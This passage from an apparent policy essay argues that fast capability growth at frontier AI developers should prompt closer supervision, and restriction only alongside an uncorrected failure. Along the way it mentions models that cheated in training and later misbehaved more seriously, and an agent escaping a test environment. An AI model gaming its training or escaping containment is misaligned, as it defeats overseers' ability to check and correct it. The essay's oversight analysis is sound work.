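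Some people reject the remedy altogether. Clark describes one possible US strategy for AI, called Acceleration, that treats limits on AI as more dangerous than AI itself. On this view, companies will make AI safer as they compete to improve their products. The fall in cheating among Google's models fits this view, as does Amodei's point that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about later models. But a developer can learn only from failures that it notices and that leave it able to try again. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, so some faults may grow while nobody is looking for them.

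### Growth as a reason to look

The case for using growth to prompt scrutiny holds despite most of these problems, but growth would serve a different purpose than it does in banking. The FDIC supervises thousands of banks and has to decide which ones to examine first. There are so few frontier AI developers that a government could place evaluators inside all of them permanently. With evaluators in place, growth is most useful for deciding when to examine a developer more closely, for instance by repeating dangerous-capability tests or checking whether the safety staff has grown along with the research.

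Such a trigger can work with a rough measure and an arbitrary threshold. If a developer's internal scores rise above its own trend for two models in a row and the cause turns out to be harmless, the false alarm takes up a few weeks of evaluators' time and causes the developer some disruption. The supervisor should compare the developer with its own past, use unreleased models, and ask about safeguards directly instead of inferring them from how fast its scores rise. It should also keep examining developers whose scores rise slowly, because they can have weak controls too.

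### Growth as a reason to restrict

Restrictions need better evidence than growth alone, because a mistaken one delays useful products and may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Nobody knows what rate of growth is dangerous, and it isn't clear that fast-growing developers have weaker checks than slow-growing ones. The company with some of the fastest recent progress also has the lowest cheating rates.

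Growth could reasonably determine whether a supervisor must act on a specific failure it has already found. Bank law already makes extra measures mandatory when a bank has left a failure uncorrected and has also had "extraordinary growth". For AI, the failure might be that an agent escaped from a test environment, or that the share of actions reviewed was below an agreed minimum. If the developer had not fixed it and was also growing unusually fast, the supervisor would be required, not just allowed, to restrict the company.

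A supporter of earlier limits could answer that waiting for a failure is too risky if the first serious one might be irreversible. The sum behind this answer is simple. A pause is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe > cost of the pause.

If a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a pause, the pause only has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. This argument is serious, but it hardly depends on growth. The same calculation would justify stopping a slow-growing developer whose models were as dangerous and whose safeguards were as weak. Growth figures also can't establish that a pause would lower the probability by that much once rivals have reacted to it. Faster growth mainly leaves the supervisor less time to find out whether it would.
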